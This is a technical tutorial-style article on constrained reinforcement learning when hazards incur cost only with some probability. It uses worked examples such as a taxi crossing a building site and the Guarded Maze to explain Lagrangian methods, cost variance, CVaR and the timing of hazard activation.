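# Safe reinforcement learning when hazards are triggered only with some probability

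## Rewards, costs and safety limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. In safe reinforcement learning, the program must also keep some measure of harm below a limit, at least once training is over and preferably during training too, because a robot can hurt people while it is still learning not to. Most research in this area deals with dangers that do harm every time the program meets them, but many real dangers do harm only some of the time. For example, a building site is risky to drive through while the crane is working and harmless when it is idle. A limit on harm means something different when the same drive can do no harm one day and a great deal the next.

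### The agent, its reward and its cost

In a self-driving taxi, for example, the driving program is the *agent*. At each moment it is in some *state* (the taxi's position and speed, and the traffic around it) and chooses an *action*, such as braking or turning left. The action leads to a new state and earns a *reward*, such as points for progress towards the destination. A *policy*, written π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It may give each action a probability, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. One trip from pick-up to drop-off is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

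Safety enters as a second running total. Suppose the shortest route to the station runs through a building site, and every second inside the site adds 1 to a *cost*. The site is then the *hazard zone*, and the designer sets a *budget* d for the total cost of a trip. The formal name for this arrangement is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function r, a cost function c that is never negative, an episode length T and the budget d. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.) The task is to

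maximise J_R(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy π might produce. The second line is the *expected-cost constraint*. Many papers also discount later rewards and costs, so that distant ones count for less, and some use several costs with a budget for each.

Eitan Altman set out the theory of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) in a 1999 book. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed making CMDPs the standard formalism for safe learning. *CRAX*, by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), still describes a limit on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted kind of constraint. Both papers set this limit, d, to 25 in their experiments. With the 1,000-step episodes that Ray and colleagues used, and a cost of 1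 per unsafe step, this permits unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps on average.

### Why not just subtract a penalty?

The obvious alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every unsafe step and train as usual. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks for testing safe learning, illustrates the problem with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. Under a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly notes that an agent given a penalty of −100 for a collision may still collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere, or if its estimates of the consequences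 are poor.

The right penalty is hard to find even in a simple example. Suppose the route through the building site earns the taxi a return of 10 at a cost of 50, the long way round earns 6 at no cost, and the budget is 25. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the site route scores 10 − 50λ and the detour scores 6, so they break even at λ = 0.08. With a penalty of 0.07 the taxi always drives through the site, at twice the budget, and with 0.09 it never does. The best policy within the budget takes the site route on half of all trips, for an average return of 8 and an average cost of 25. No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimum, because at 0.08 every mixture of the two routes scores the same. In a real task the designer also doesn't know the returns and costs of the routes beforehand, which is why Ray and colleagues object that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds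 to which safety requirement. A penalty that is too small teaches unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may leave the agent unable to learn anything.

Their second objection is that a fixed penalty ignores harm done during training, even if the finished policy is safe. They also argue that safety requirements naturally have a threshold, that reducing cost below it makes the system no safer in any useful sense, and that a budget expresses this threshold directly.

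Critics reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it makes the agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues answer that engineers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with reward functions. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over from one task to another more easily than a reward does. Separating cost from reward removes the need to set an exchange rate between them, but it does not ensure that the cost measures the right thing.

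### The Lagrangian method

Most algorithms for CMDPs look for the exchange rate while they learn the policy. They fold the constraint into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which Bista describes as a learned price of constraint violation. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
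2. Hold λ fixed and change the policy a little in the direction that raises L.
3. Compare the average cost with the budget and update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.

If the average cost is above the limit d, the penalty on cost increases, which discourages unsafe actions in the next round. If the average cost is below d, the penalty decreases, but never below zero, because a negative penalty would reward the agent for doing harm.

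In the taxi example, take η = 0.001 and start from λ = 0. The site route scores best, the average cost is 50, and the excess of 25 adds 0.025 to λ. After four rounds λ has reached 0.1, which is above the break-even point, and the taxi switches to the detour. The cost is now 25 below the limit, so λ drops to 0.075, the taxi goes back to the site, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over these cycles, the cost is exactly at the limit, but every second policy is at double the limit. The example exaggerates the oscillation, since a real policy changes gradually and need not flip from one route to the other, but the problem is familiar. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reported that the multiplier oscillates and overshoots, causing violations during training. They pointed out that the usual update works like an integral controller,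 which responds to the accumulated sum of past errors, and they added terms for the current error and its rate of change (PID stands for proportional, integral, derivative).

A smaller step size damps the swings but slows the response. Solving for λ exactly at each round would be worse, because for a fixed policy the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so its minimum is at zero when the cost is under the limit and at infinity when it is over. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to explain why the learning rate matters so much. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a penalty that switches on only after the mean cost exceeds the limit will lag behind the policy whenever cost estimates arrive late. A very large λ is also a problem because it forces large, abrupt changes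 to the policy. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) moderates these changes by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ.

The Lagrangian method therefore offers limited guarantees. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) note that it has no general guarantee on how fast it converges and no intuitive way to choose the starting value of λ, and that policies produced during training may break the cost limit. In practice, it controls costs fairly well. Ray and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm) across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments. At the end of training, its average excess over the cost limit was 2.6% of ordinary PPO's.

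### The cost critic

In step 2 of the cycle, the algorithm has to work out which decisions led to the cost, and the average cost of a batch doesn't show this. In a trip with a total cost of 50, most of the steps that led to the building site were harmless in themselves. The algorithm therefore trains a *cost critic*, a second neural network alongside the reward critic, which estimates future reward. The cost critic supplies V_C(s), the cost still to come from state s under the current policy, and Q_C(s, a), the same quantity when the agent first takes action a. The difference, A_C = Q_C − V_C, is the *cost advantage*, which is positive when an action leads to a higher cost than the policy's average in that state. The reward critic gives a reward advantage A_R in the same way, and the policy update increases the probability of actions for which A_R − λA_C is positive.

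Suppose the taxi currently takes each route half the time at the junction before the site. Its expected return there is 8 and its expected cost is 25. Turning into the site has a reward advantage of 10 − 8 = 2 and a cost advantage of 50 − 25 = 25. The combined advantage is 2 − 25λ. If λ is 0.05, this equals 0.75 and training makes the turn more frequent. If λ is 0.1, it equals −0.5 and training makes the turn less frequent.

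After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's forecast for the previous state slightly towards the sum of the cost just incurred and the forecast for the next state. Over many trips, these updates carry the cost inside the site back to the forecast at the junction. The critic learns to estimate the expected cost only from sampled costs, so its forecasts can be no better than the samples in the data.

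*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains the advantage of training two critics, one for the reward r and one for the cost c, over training a single critic on the penalised reward r − λc. With a single critic, every large change in λ makes all the learned values out of date, and relearning them is slow. Two separate critics stay valid when λ changes, because the algorithm applies λ only when it combines them.

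Standard PPO-Lagrangian, as described in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), computes the multiplier λ from the measured mean cost of the episodes in the latest batch. Liu and colleagues instead compute it from the critics' estimates, which lets them reuse old data but makes λ depend on how accurate the cost critic is.

### The total cost of an episode is a random number

The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d limits the average cost over episodes, so a single episode can exceed d. An episode's total cost varies with the starting state, chance events along the way and any randomness in the policy. Its distribution has a mean, a variance that measures spread around the mean, and a tail of rare, high-cost episodes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a chemical plant that has a maximum temperature, where the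 CMDP allows individual violations and limits only their average cost over many episodes.

Three taxis can all have a mean cost of 25 per trip. The first incurs a cost of exactly 25 on every trip. The second incurs 50 on half its trips and nothing on the rest, so its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 25. The third incurs 2,500 on one trip in a hundred and nothing on the rest, so its standard deviation is about 249. All three are equally safe under the expected-cost constraint. Limits on the variance, or on the average cost of the worst episodes (the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR), would distinguish them.

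Measured costs show the same thing less starkly. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the cost distribution during training for a simulated car that has to reach a goal among hazards. With a Lagrangian version of TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, a relative of PPO), the mean cost was 16.65, but the highest-cost 10% of episodes had costs of at least 51, and the highest-cost 1% at least 64. The PID version of the multiplier lowered the mean to 13.72 but raised the threshold for the highest-cost 1% to 83. Choosing between the two algorithms by mean cost would therefore favour the one with the heavier extreme tail.

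### Chance and ignorance

Such numbers involve two kinds of uncertainty. If a die is loaded to land on six with probability 0.3, a player who knows this still cannot predict the next roll, and watching another thousand rolls won't help. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows all the probabilities. A player who doesn't know how the die is loaded is also uncertain about the 0.3 itself. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which data can reduce. The standard error of the player's estimate is about 0.046 after 100 rolls and about 0.005 after 10,000.

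For a fixed policy in a fixed environment, the spread and tail of the total cost are aleatoric, while uncertainty about the values of the mean, spread and tail is epistemic. The two need to be handled differently. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models the next state as an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. Its algorithm averages the cost over the noise, but requires that average to stay within the budget for every function in a set of sampled guesses. More data do not reduce the noise, but they bring the guesses closer together, so the agent can be less cautious. The algorithm also needs enough prior knowledge to identify at least one safe policy before learning begins.

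### When every entry costs something

In the standard benchmarks, an agent incurs a cost whenever it enters a hazard zone. By default, the Safety Gym environments of Ray and colleagues give a cost of 1 at each step on which the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Their successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), likewise describes hazards as areas that result in costs when an agent enters them. Tomilin and colleagues let the cost of some hazards grow with how far the agent has strayed inside, but the cost is still determined by the agent's position.

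This makes the budget easy to interpret. If each step in the zone costs exactly 1, then J_C is the expected number of steps spent there. Chow and colleagues show that this number is at least the probability of entering the zone, so a budget of 0.05 also keeps the chance of any visit to 5% or less, while a budget of 25 puts no limit on that chance. Learning is also easier, because a single visit shows that the zone is costly, and an episode without cost means that the agent stayed out.

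None of this holds if the zone imposes its cost only with probability p, as in the robot task of *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023), where hazards penalise the robot only rarely. A taxi may then cross the building site many times and incur no cost, and two taxis that drive identically may have very different total costs. This raises the questions of what a limit on cost still restrains and how an agent can learn to respect it from episodes in which usually nothing bad happens.

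## How a probabilistic hazard is modelled

A hazard that does harm only some of the time needs a random switch as well as a hazard zone. A simple model writes the cost at step t as a product of three factors:

c_t = Z_t × A_t × L.

Z_t is 1 when the agent is in the hazard zone and 0 otherwise. A_t is 1 when the hazard is active and 0 otherwise. For the taxi, Z_t records whether it is on the building site and A_t whether the crane is working. The agent's behaviour determines Z_t but does not affect A_t, which is a Bernoulli draw that equals 1 with the *activation probability* p. L is the *severity*, the size of the cost when both Z_t and A_t are 1.

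Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary hazard used in the standard benchmarks. When p is below 1 and L is fixed, a step in the zone has an average cost of pL and a variance of p(1 − p)L². Hazards with the same average cost can therefore have very different variances, like the three taxis with a mean cost of 25.

### Four design choices

The formula does not specify when A_t is drawn. Under *per-step activation*, the environment draws A_t afresh at every step in the zone, as if the crane swung loads across the road at unpredictable moments. Under *per-episode activation*, it draws A once at the start and keeps the result until the end, as if the crane either worked all day or stood idle all day. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such conditions as a *context*, a set of variables that the environment draws before the episode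 and that affect later transitions and rewards. A context can also hold a series of draws. In one of their tasks, the agent's car follows an erratic driver who makes 20 random manoeuvres, one every 1.5 seconds, each with a 0.002 probability of being a hard brake. The context is the list of manoeuvres, and about 4% of lists contain a hard brake.

The designer also decides whether the agent can see when the hazard is active. If it can, the agent can enter while the hazard is off and wait or go round while it is on. If it can't, the agent has to decide based on the probability that the hazard is active. When a hidden hazard is drawn once per episode, the agent's position doesn't contain everything relevant to the next cost, because a cost one step ago means that the hazard is active for the rest of the episode. The problem is then no longer Markov in the agent's observations, and an agent with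 memory can do better than one without. Hidden per-step draws don't cause this difficulty when p is known, because the last draw doesn't help predict the next.

Greenberg and colleagues call the uncertainty about such conditions epistemic. It is aleatoric by the usual definition, because the agent can't learn from past episodes whether the hazard is active in the current one.

The severity L may be fixed or random. If L is fixed, the total cost of an episode of T steps can't exceed T × L. If L comes from a distribution with no upper limit, an agent that enters the zone can't be certain of staying within any budget.

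Finally, the environment can record harm as a separate cost with its own limit, or subtract it from the reward. With a separate cost, the worst episodes are those with the most harm. If harm is subtracted from the reward, the worst episodes are those with the lowest returns, and they may include episodes where the agent met no hazard but never reached its goal.

### Other ways for chance to enter

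A probabilistic hazard differs from noisy movement. In the maze task of Greenberg and colleagues, each move has added noise, so the agent may not land where it aimed. This makes Z_t random. An agent that means to stay out of a zone may drift into it, and can protect itself by keeping a wider margin. With random activation, the agent fully controls whether it enters the zone but not the penalty it receives for entering.

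*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Safety-Gymnasium task called PointButton1, in which a robot has to press the right button while avoiding static and moving obstacles. Although some obstacles move, a collision always incurs a cost of 1. The robot has simulated lidar readings of the distance to nearby objects, so it can slow down or steer away.

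An adversary would activate the hazard when it does the most damage. If it can do so whenever the agent enters, p is in effect 1, and the only defence is to stay out. A Bernoulli draw doesn't depend on the agent's plans, so a quick crossing may be a reasonable gamble. The two cases are mathematically connected. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that optimising a risk-averse measure such as CVaR is equivalent to optimising the average against an opponent who picks the worst distribution from a limited set. For CVaR with a tail of size α, the opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, it can turn a 10% hazard into a certainty, but can raise a 1% hazard only to 10%.

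With a probabilistic hazard, the cost of a route varies while the cost limit stays fixed, but the limit could also vary. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) presents a route planner that accepts a new cost limit without retraining, and tests it with limits of 4, 7 and 10 in the same maze. However, the operator sets the limit before the planner starts to search. If the limit changed at random after the agent had set off, a route with a known cost might turn out to exceed it.

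### Hazards that the environment redraws at every step

Most of the published test environments use per-step activation and subtract the harm from the reward. The simplest is a car on a straight line, which Armengol Urpí and colleagues designed to model the risk of a crash or a speeding fine. The agent sees its position and speed and chooses an acceleration between −1 and 1. It starts from rest and has up to 400 steps of 0.1 time units to reach a point 2.5 units away. The reward at each step is

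R = −10 + 370 × (at the goal) − 25 × (speed above 1) × B,

where B is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The hazard zone here is a range of speeds and not a place. A step above the limit loses 5 on average, while every extra step on the road loses 10, and full acceleration turns out to have the higher average return.

The same paper adds hazards to three simulated robots from a standard collection of recorded data, which an agent has to learn from without further trials. The original tasks were deterministic, so they had no risk for an agent to be averse to. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, may now lose 70 points at any step when it runs too fast, to represent a breakdown. Walker2d, which has two legs, and Hopper, which has one, may lose points when they lean too far. At twice the permitted lean, the robot always falls and the episode ends.

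Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, instead tie the hazard to a region of space. In Risky PointMass, a point moves around a unit square towards a goal near one corner, and a disc of radius 0.3 covers the middle. Each step inside the disc has a 0.1 probability of incurring a penalty of 50. The point can move at most 0.1 along each axis per step, so crossing the disc diagonally takes at least four steps. A four-step crossing incurs an average penalty of 20, but about two in three such crossings incur none.

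In the second task, Risky Ant, a four-legged robot can cross or avoid a disc of radius 3. The appendix gives two conflicting descriptions of the hazard, first a loss of 50 with probability 0.1 and, two sentences later, a loss of 90 with probability 0.05. The first version looks like a copying error because it matches the PointMass description almost word for word. A stopping distance of 0.1, which the text then replaces with 1, looks like another. The average loss per step is similar in the two versions, at 5 and 4.5, but the standard deviation is 15 in the first and about 20 in the second.

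In both tasks, Ma and colleagues also count violations, which they define as time steps the agent spends inside the disc, whether or not it loses anything. This count measures exposure (Z_t alone), so it shows that a policy is taking risks even when those risks have not led to a loss. It does not measure how much harm those risks do.

In *RAMAC*, Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026) reuse the three robot tasks but halve the probability of the HalfCheetah loss to 0.05, keeping its size at 70. This also halves the average loss per step in the zone, so scores on this robot aren't directly comparable with those of Armengol Urpí and colleagues. They add the random losses to the recorded rewards before training and use the same hazard in testing. The learner's inputs never indicate the hazard, so it has to infer the danger from the rewards.

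Fukazawa and colleagues also built a task with a single decision. Actions on an outer ring earn about 9 but lose 40 with probability 0.05, so they average about 7. Actions in the centre earn about 5 without this risk. Each episode has only one step, so per-step and per-episode activation are the same.

Lu and colleagues use a separate cost. In the basic version of their maze, each step in a hazardous area has a cost of exactly 1. In the stochastic version, the cost is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. In terms of the formula, the hazard is active with probability 2/3, and its severity is then 1 or 2 with equal probability. The average cost is still 1, so any difference between the two versions comes from randomness alone. However, the randomness is mild. The total cost of ten hazardous steps averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, and the environment has no rare, severe hazards.

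The table compares the per-step hazards. The last two columns follow from the probability and the loss.

| Task | Source | Hazard zone | Probability | Loss | Mean loss per step in zone | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Armengol Urpí and colleagues | Speed above 1 | 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | Armengol Urpí and colleagues | Speed above 4 or 10, depending on the data | 0.1 | 70 | 7 | 21 |
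| HalfCheetah | Fukazawa and colleagues | Speed above 5 or 10, depending on the data | 0.05 | 70 | 3.5 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Both | Lean above 0.1 radians | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| Walker2d | Both | Lean above 0.5 radians | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 9 |
| Risky PointMass | Ma and colleagues | Disc of radius 0.3 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| Risky Ant | Ma and colleagues | Disc of radius 3 | 0.05 (or 0.1) | 90 (or 50) | 4.5 (or 5) | 19.6 (or 15) |
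| Stochastic maze | Lu and colleagues | Hazardous areas | 2/3 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

### The Guarded Maze

The best-known hazard with per-episode activation is the guard in the original Guarded Maze of Greenberg and colleagues. An agent starts at a random point in the lower half of a grid and earns 16 points for reaching a target. It loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path runs through a zone where a guard is on duty in 20% of episodes and demands a payment if the agent passes. The payment follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 32, so small payments are the most common but there is no maximum. The agent sees its own location, but not the guard or the size of the payment.

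A crossing therefore costs 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 19.2. About 12% of crossings cost more than the 16 points earned for reaching the target. The random payment size makes the worst crossings much more expensive. With exponentially distributed payments, the worst 5% of crossings cost about 76 points on average. If every guard demanded exactly 32, they would cost 32 each, and the mean over all crossings would still be 6.4.

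McCarthy and colleagues turned this maze into a constrained problem, and their version is simple enough to serve as a running example. The agent starts in the lower left quarter, observes only its coordinates, and has 100 steps to reach the goal. As before, it loses a point for each of the first 32 steps and earns 16 at the goal. A cell in the upper right corner gives a bonus of 1, which encourages the agent to explore the long path. The harm is now a separate cost with a budget of 5:

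- The short path costs 2 if there is no guard and 20 if there is one. The environment places the guard at the start of the episode with probability p, which is 0.15 in one version and 0.10 in the other, and the agent can't see it.
- The long path always costs 4 and earns less reward, because it takes more steps.

The short path has a fixed cost of 2 plus a hazard of severity 18 that is triggered with probability p, so its mean cost is 2 + 18p. This is 4.7 when p = 0.15 and 3.8 when p = 0.10, both within the budget of 5. The mean reaches 5 only at p = 1/6. However, the actual cost of a crossing is either 2, well below the budget, or 20, four times the budget.

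McCarthy and colleagues describe the short path as having the lower mean cost. This is true at p = 0.10, but at p = 0.15 the short path's mean cost is 4.7, compared with 4 for the long path. The two means are equal at p = 1/9. In either version, an agent that only has to keep its mean cost within the budget may take the short path, but an agent that has to keep every episode within the budget must take the long one.

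The task is difficult because the guard is hidden. An agent that could see from the start whether the guard was there would take the short path when it was absent and the long path when it was present. Its cost would never exceed 4, and its mean cost would be 2.3 when p = 0.15 and 2.2 when p = 0.10. It would also earn more reward on average than an agent that always takes the long path.

### The effect of timing

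Two hazards with the same zone, probability and severity can produce very different totals, depending on when the draw takes place. Suppose an agent spends ten steps in a zone with probability p = 0.1 and severity L = 1. With either timing, each step adds 0.1 to the total on average, so the mean total is 1.

With per-step activation, the hazard is drawn independently at each of the ten steps of the crossing, and the total cost is the number of activations. The total is 0 in about 35% of episodes, 1 in 39%, 2 in 19% and 3 or more in 7%. With per-episode activation, the total is 0 in 90% of episodes and 10 in the remaining 10%, where every step has a cost of 1.

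| Measure of the total cost | Per-step activation | Per-episode activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.9 | 9 |
| Chance of any cost | 65% | 10% |
| Chance of a total above 1 | 26% | 10% |
| Chance of a total above 2 | 7% | 10% |
| CVaR, worst 10% of episodes | about 2.85 | 10 |

In the first column, the CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which consist of the 7% with a cost of 3 or more and enough episodes with a cost of 2 to make up the rest. In the second column, the worst 10% are exactly the episodes in which the hazard was active.

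Which hazard is safer therefore depends on how safety is measured. A hospital robot that must not bump into anyone is safer with per-episode activation, because 90% of its trips are free of harm. A machine that can withstand two knocks but not ten is safer with per-step activation. Even when the measure is the probability of a bad event, the ranking reverses if the definition of "bad" changes from a total above 1 to a total above 2.

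For a visit of n steps, the variance of the total cost is np(1 − p)L² with per-step activation and n²p(1 − p)L² with per-episode activation, so the gap grows with the length of the visit. The chance of any cost is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and p in the second. With p = 0.1, cutting the visit from ten steps to five lowers this chance from 65% to 41% under per-step activation. Under per-episode activation, the chance stays at 10%, but the total cost when the hazard is active halves.

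Many real hazards fall between these extremes, because they start at random and then persist for a while. McCarthy and colleagues also use CityLearn, which simulates energy management in buildings. Its power cuts affect about 10% of the time steps and can last several hours. If the activations at any two steps have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is np(1 − p)L² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. In the ten-step example, it rises from 0.9 when ρ = 0 to 4.95 when ρ = 0.5 and 9 when ρ = 1. For power cuts, the correlation fades as the steps get further apart, so the formula is only a guide. Unlike in the other environments, the agent in CityLearn can't leave the zone, because a power cut affects the building whatever the agent does. It can only reduce the severity by storing electricity in a battery beforehand.

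One advantage of persistence is that it gives the agent a warning. In the ten-step example with per-episode activation, an agent that remembers the first cost and can leave at once incurs a cost of 1 in a bad episode instead of 10, which lowers its mean cost from 1 to 0.1. With per-step activation, a cost is no reason to leave, since the next step is exactly as dangerous as before. In the Guarded Maze, memory doesn't help either, because the agent discovers the guard only by incurring the full cost of 20.

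## Limits on expected cost

Under an expected-cost constraint, a designer could replace a cost of L that occurs with probability p by a guaranteed cost of pL, and the best policy would stay the same. A probabilistic hazard is therefore arguably not a new problem under this constraint.

### Why a certain cost could stand in for the hazard

Let q_t(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. Theorists call this the *occupancy measure*. If z(s, a) is 1 inside the hazard zone and 0 outside it, the mean total cost is

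J_C(π) = Σ q_t(s, a) × z(s, a) × p × L,

summed over all steps, states and actions. Only the product of p and L matters here. A hazard with p = 0.1 and L = 10, one with p = 0.001 and L = 1,000, and a certain cost of 1 all give every policy the same mean cost. The rewards don't change either, so the same policies meet the limit and the same one is best.

Theoretical work often defines the cost of an action as a random variable but uses only its mean in the constraint, as in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) and *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023). The expected total cost is then linear in the occupancy measure, so a standard linear programme can find the best policy. *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning* (Merlis, Baudry and Perchet, 2024) likewise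 notes that, for an agent with no advance information, the transition probabilities and mean rewards are enough to calculate the best achievable return.

The argument rests on five premises:

- The limit applies to the mean.
- Costs add up, so that the harm in an episode is the sum of the harm at each step.
- The activation probability depends only on the current state and action.
- The agent learns nothing about whether the hazard is active before it commits itself.
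- The agent or its designer knows p and L.

It also assumes that activation affects only the cost. Suppose the first activation ends the episode, as a serious crash would. With p = 0.1 and L = 1 at each step, a planned ten-step crossing then has an expected cost of about 0.65 instead of 1, because many crossings stop early. The designer can still replace L by pL, but the model has to include the chance that the episode ends early.

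Harm is not additive when a machine withstands two knocks and breaks at the third. Only the third knock does any harm, so no fixed cost per knock can represent it. The usual fix is to include the number of knocks so far in the state and assign the whole cost to the third. The costs then add up again, but the chance of harm at a given spot now depends on how many knocks the machine has already taken.

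A learner also doesn't know p and L and has to work from samples, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise even when the policy is within the limit. On the short path of the Guarded Maze at p = 0.15, the mean cost is 4.7 and the budget is 5, but the measured mean of a batch of 20 episodes exceeds 5 about 35% of the time, and the multiplier then rises. This would never happen if every episode cost exactly 4.7. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), a refinement of the Lagrangian method, lists delayed or noisy cost signals as future work.

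### The Guarded Maze under a mean limit

If the premises hold, only the mean cost of the short path matters in the Guarded Maze. This mean is 2 + 18p, so the limit allows the path for p up to 1/6, even though the cost can reach 20.

Above p = 1/6, the agent can take the short path in only some episodes. At p = 0.2, the short path has a mean cost of 5.6 and the long path has a mean cost of 4. An agent that takes the short path in a fraction q of episodes has a mean cost of 5.6q + 4(1 − q), which reaches the limit of 5 when q = 0.625. Because the short path earns more reward, the best policy takes it in 62.5% of episodes.

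The same calculation for other values of p gives a surprising result:

| Activation probability p | Share of episodes on the short path | Mean cost | Share of episodes costing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 4.7 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 5 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 5 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 5 | 6.25% |

Even when the guard is always there and the short path always costs 20, four times the budget of 5, the agent may take that path in one episode out of sixteen. The long path costs 4, so the other fifteen episodes leave 15 units unspent, which offsets the 15 units by which the short path exceeds the budget. A limit on expected cost therefore never rules out a hazard completely if the agent has a route that costs less than the budget.

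A learner with a Lagrange multiplier λ reaches such policies through a break-even rule. Entering the zone for one step is worthwhile when

reward gained > λ × p × L.

With λ = 2, a hazard with p = 0.1 and L = 10 is worth entering for any gain above 2, and so is one with p = 0.01 and L = 100. In the maze, the short path's expected cost minus the long path's is 18p − 2. At p = 0.15 the limit doesn't bind, so λ falls to zero and the agent takes the short path regardless of its extra expected cost. At p = 0.2 the difference is 1.6, so if the short path earns 8 more reward than the long one, the two break even at λ = 5.

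As with the taxi's two routes, every mixture of the short and long paths scores the same at the break-even value of λ, and λ oscillates around that value. The short path is 0.6 over the budget on average and the long path is 1 under it, so λ's rises and falls cancel only if the agent takes the short path in 1/1.6 = 62.5% of episodes.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In one of its examples, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another region between them. No fixed weighting of these aims is sure to teach it the right policy. The paper's solution is to make the multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating the multiplier after training, so that the agent keeps switching between behaviours. The paper shows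 that the agent then meets its requirements with probability one, but the guarantee is for the average over an unlimited run, so individual trips in the maze would still cost 20.

### What the agent learns on the way

The equivalence also fails when the agent can find out whether the hazard is active before entering. In the Guarded Maze, an agent that could see the guard would take the short path whenever it was clear. At p = 0.2, that is 80% of episodes, more than the 62.5% allowed for an agent that can't see the guard, and the mean cost would be only 2.4. A model that gives the short path a fixed cost of 5.6 has no guard to observe, so it can't represent this policy.

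Merlis and colleagues prove that, for fixed mean rewards, seeing rewards in advance helps most when the rewards are "long shots", very large but very improbable. The same reasoning applies to hazards. If the expected cost pL is 1, an agent that sees the hazard can avoid the whole cost by detouring whenever it is active. With p = 0.5 the agent must detour on half its trips, and with p = 0.01 on only one trip in a hundred. The rarer and more severe the hazard, the more the certain-cost model underestimates the value of a warning.

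With a persistent hazard, the first cost shows the agent that the hazard is active. In the earlier ten-step zone with p = 0.1 and L = 1, leaving after that first cost lowers the mean cost from 1 to 0.1 under per-episode activation.

Suppose each step in the zone earns a reward of 1 and the budget is 0.5. With a certain cost of 0.1 per step, the agent can spend five steps there on average, for a reward of 5. With the real hazard, it can enter in every episode, stay for all ten steps in the 90% of episodes without a charge, and leave after one step in the other 10%. Its mean reward is then 9.1, at a mean cost of 0.1. Under per-step activation, where a charge doesn't predict later ones, the certain-cost model gives the right answer.

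Such a policy needs memory, or more generally a *belief*, which is the probability that the hazard is active given everything observed so far. In the ten-step zone, the belief jumps from 0.1 to either 0 or 1 after a single step. If an active hazard produced a cost with probability only 0.3 at each step, the belief would still jump to 1 at the first cost, but without one it would fall gradually, to about 0.02 after five steps.

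In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) give the agent a window of its latest observations and actions, because keeping the whole history is impractical. They prove that the resulting errors in reward and cost shrink geometrically as the window grows, and that lowering the budget by the size of the error keeps the agent within the true limit. However, a longer window also gives the agent more cases to learn. With five possible observations and four actions, a window of four observations and the three actions between them has 40,000 possible contents.

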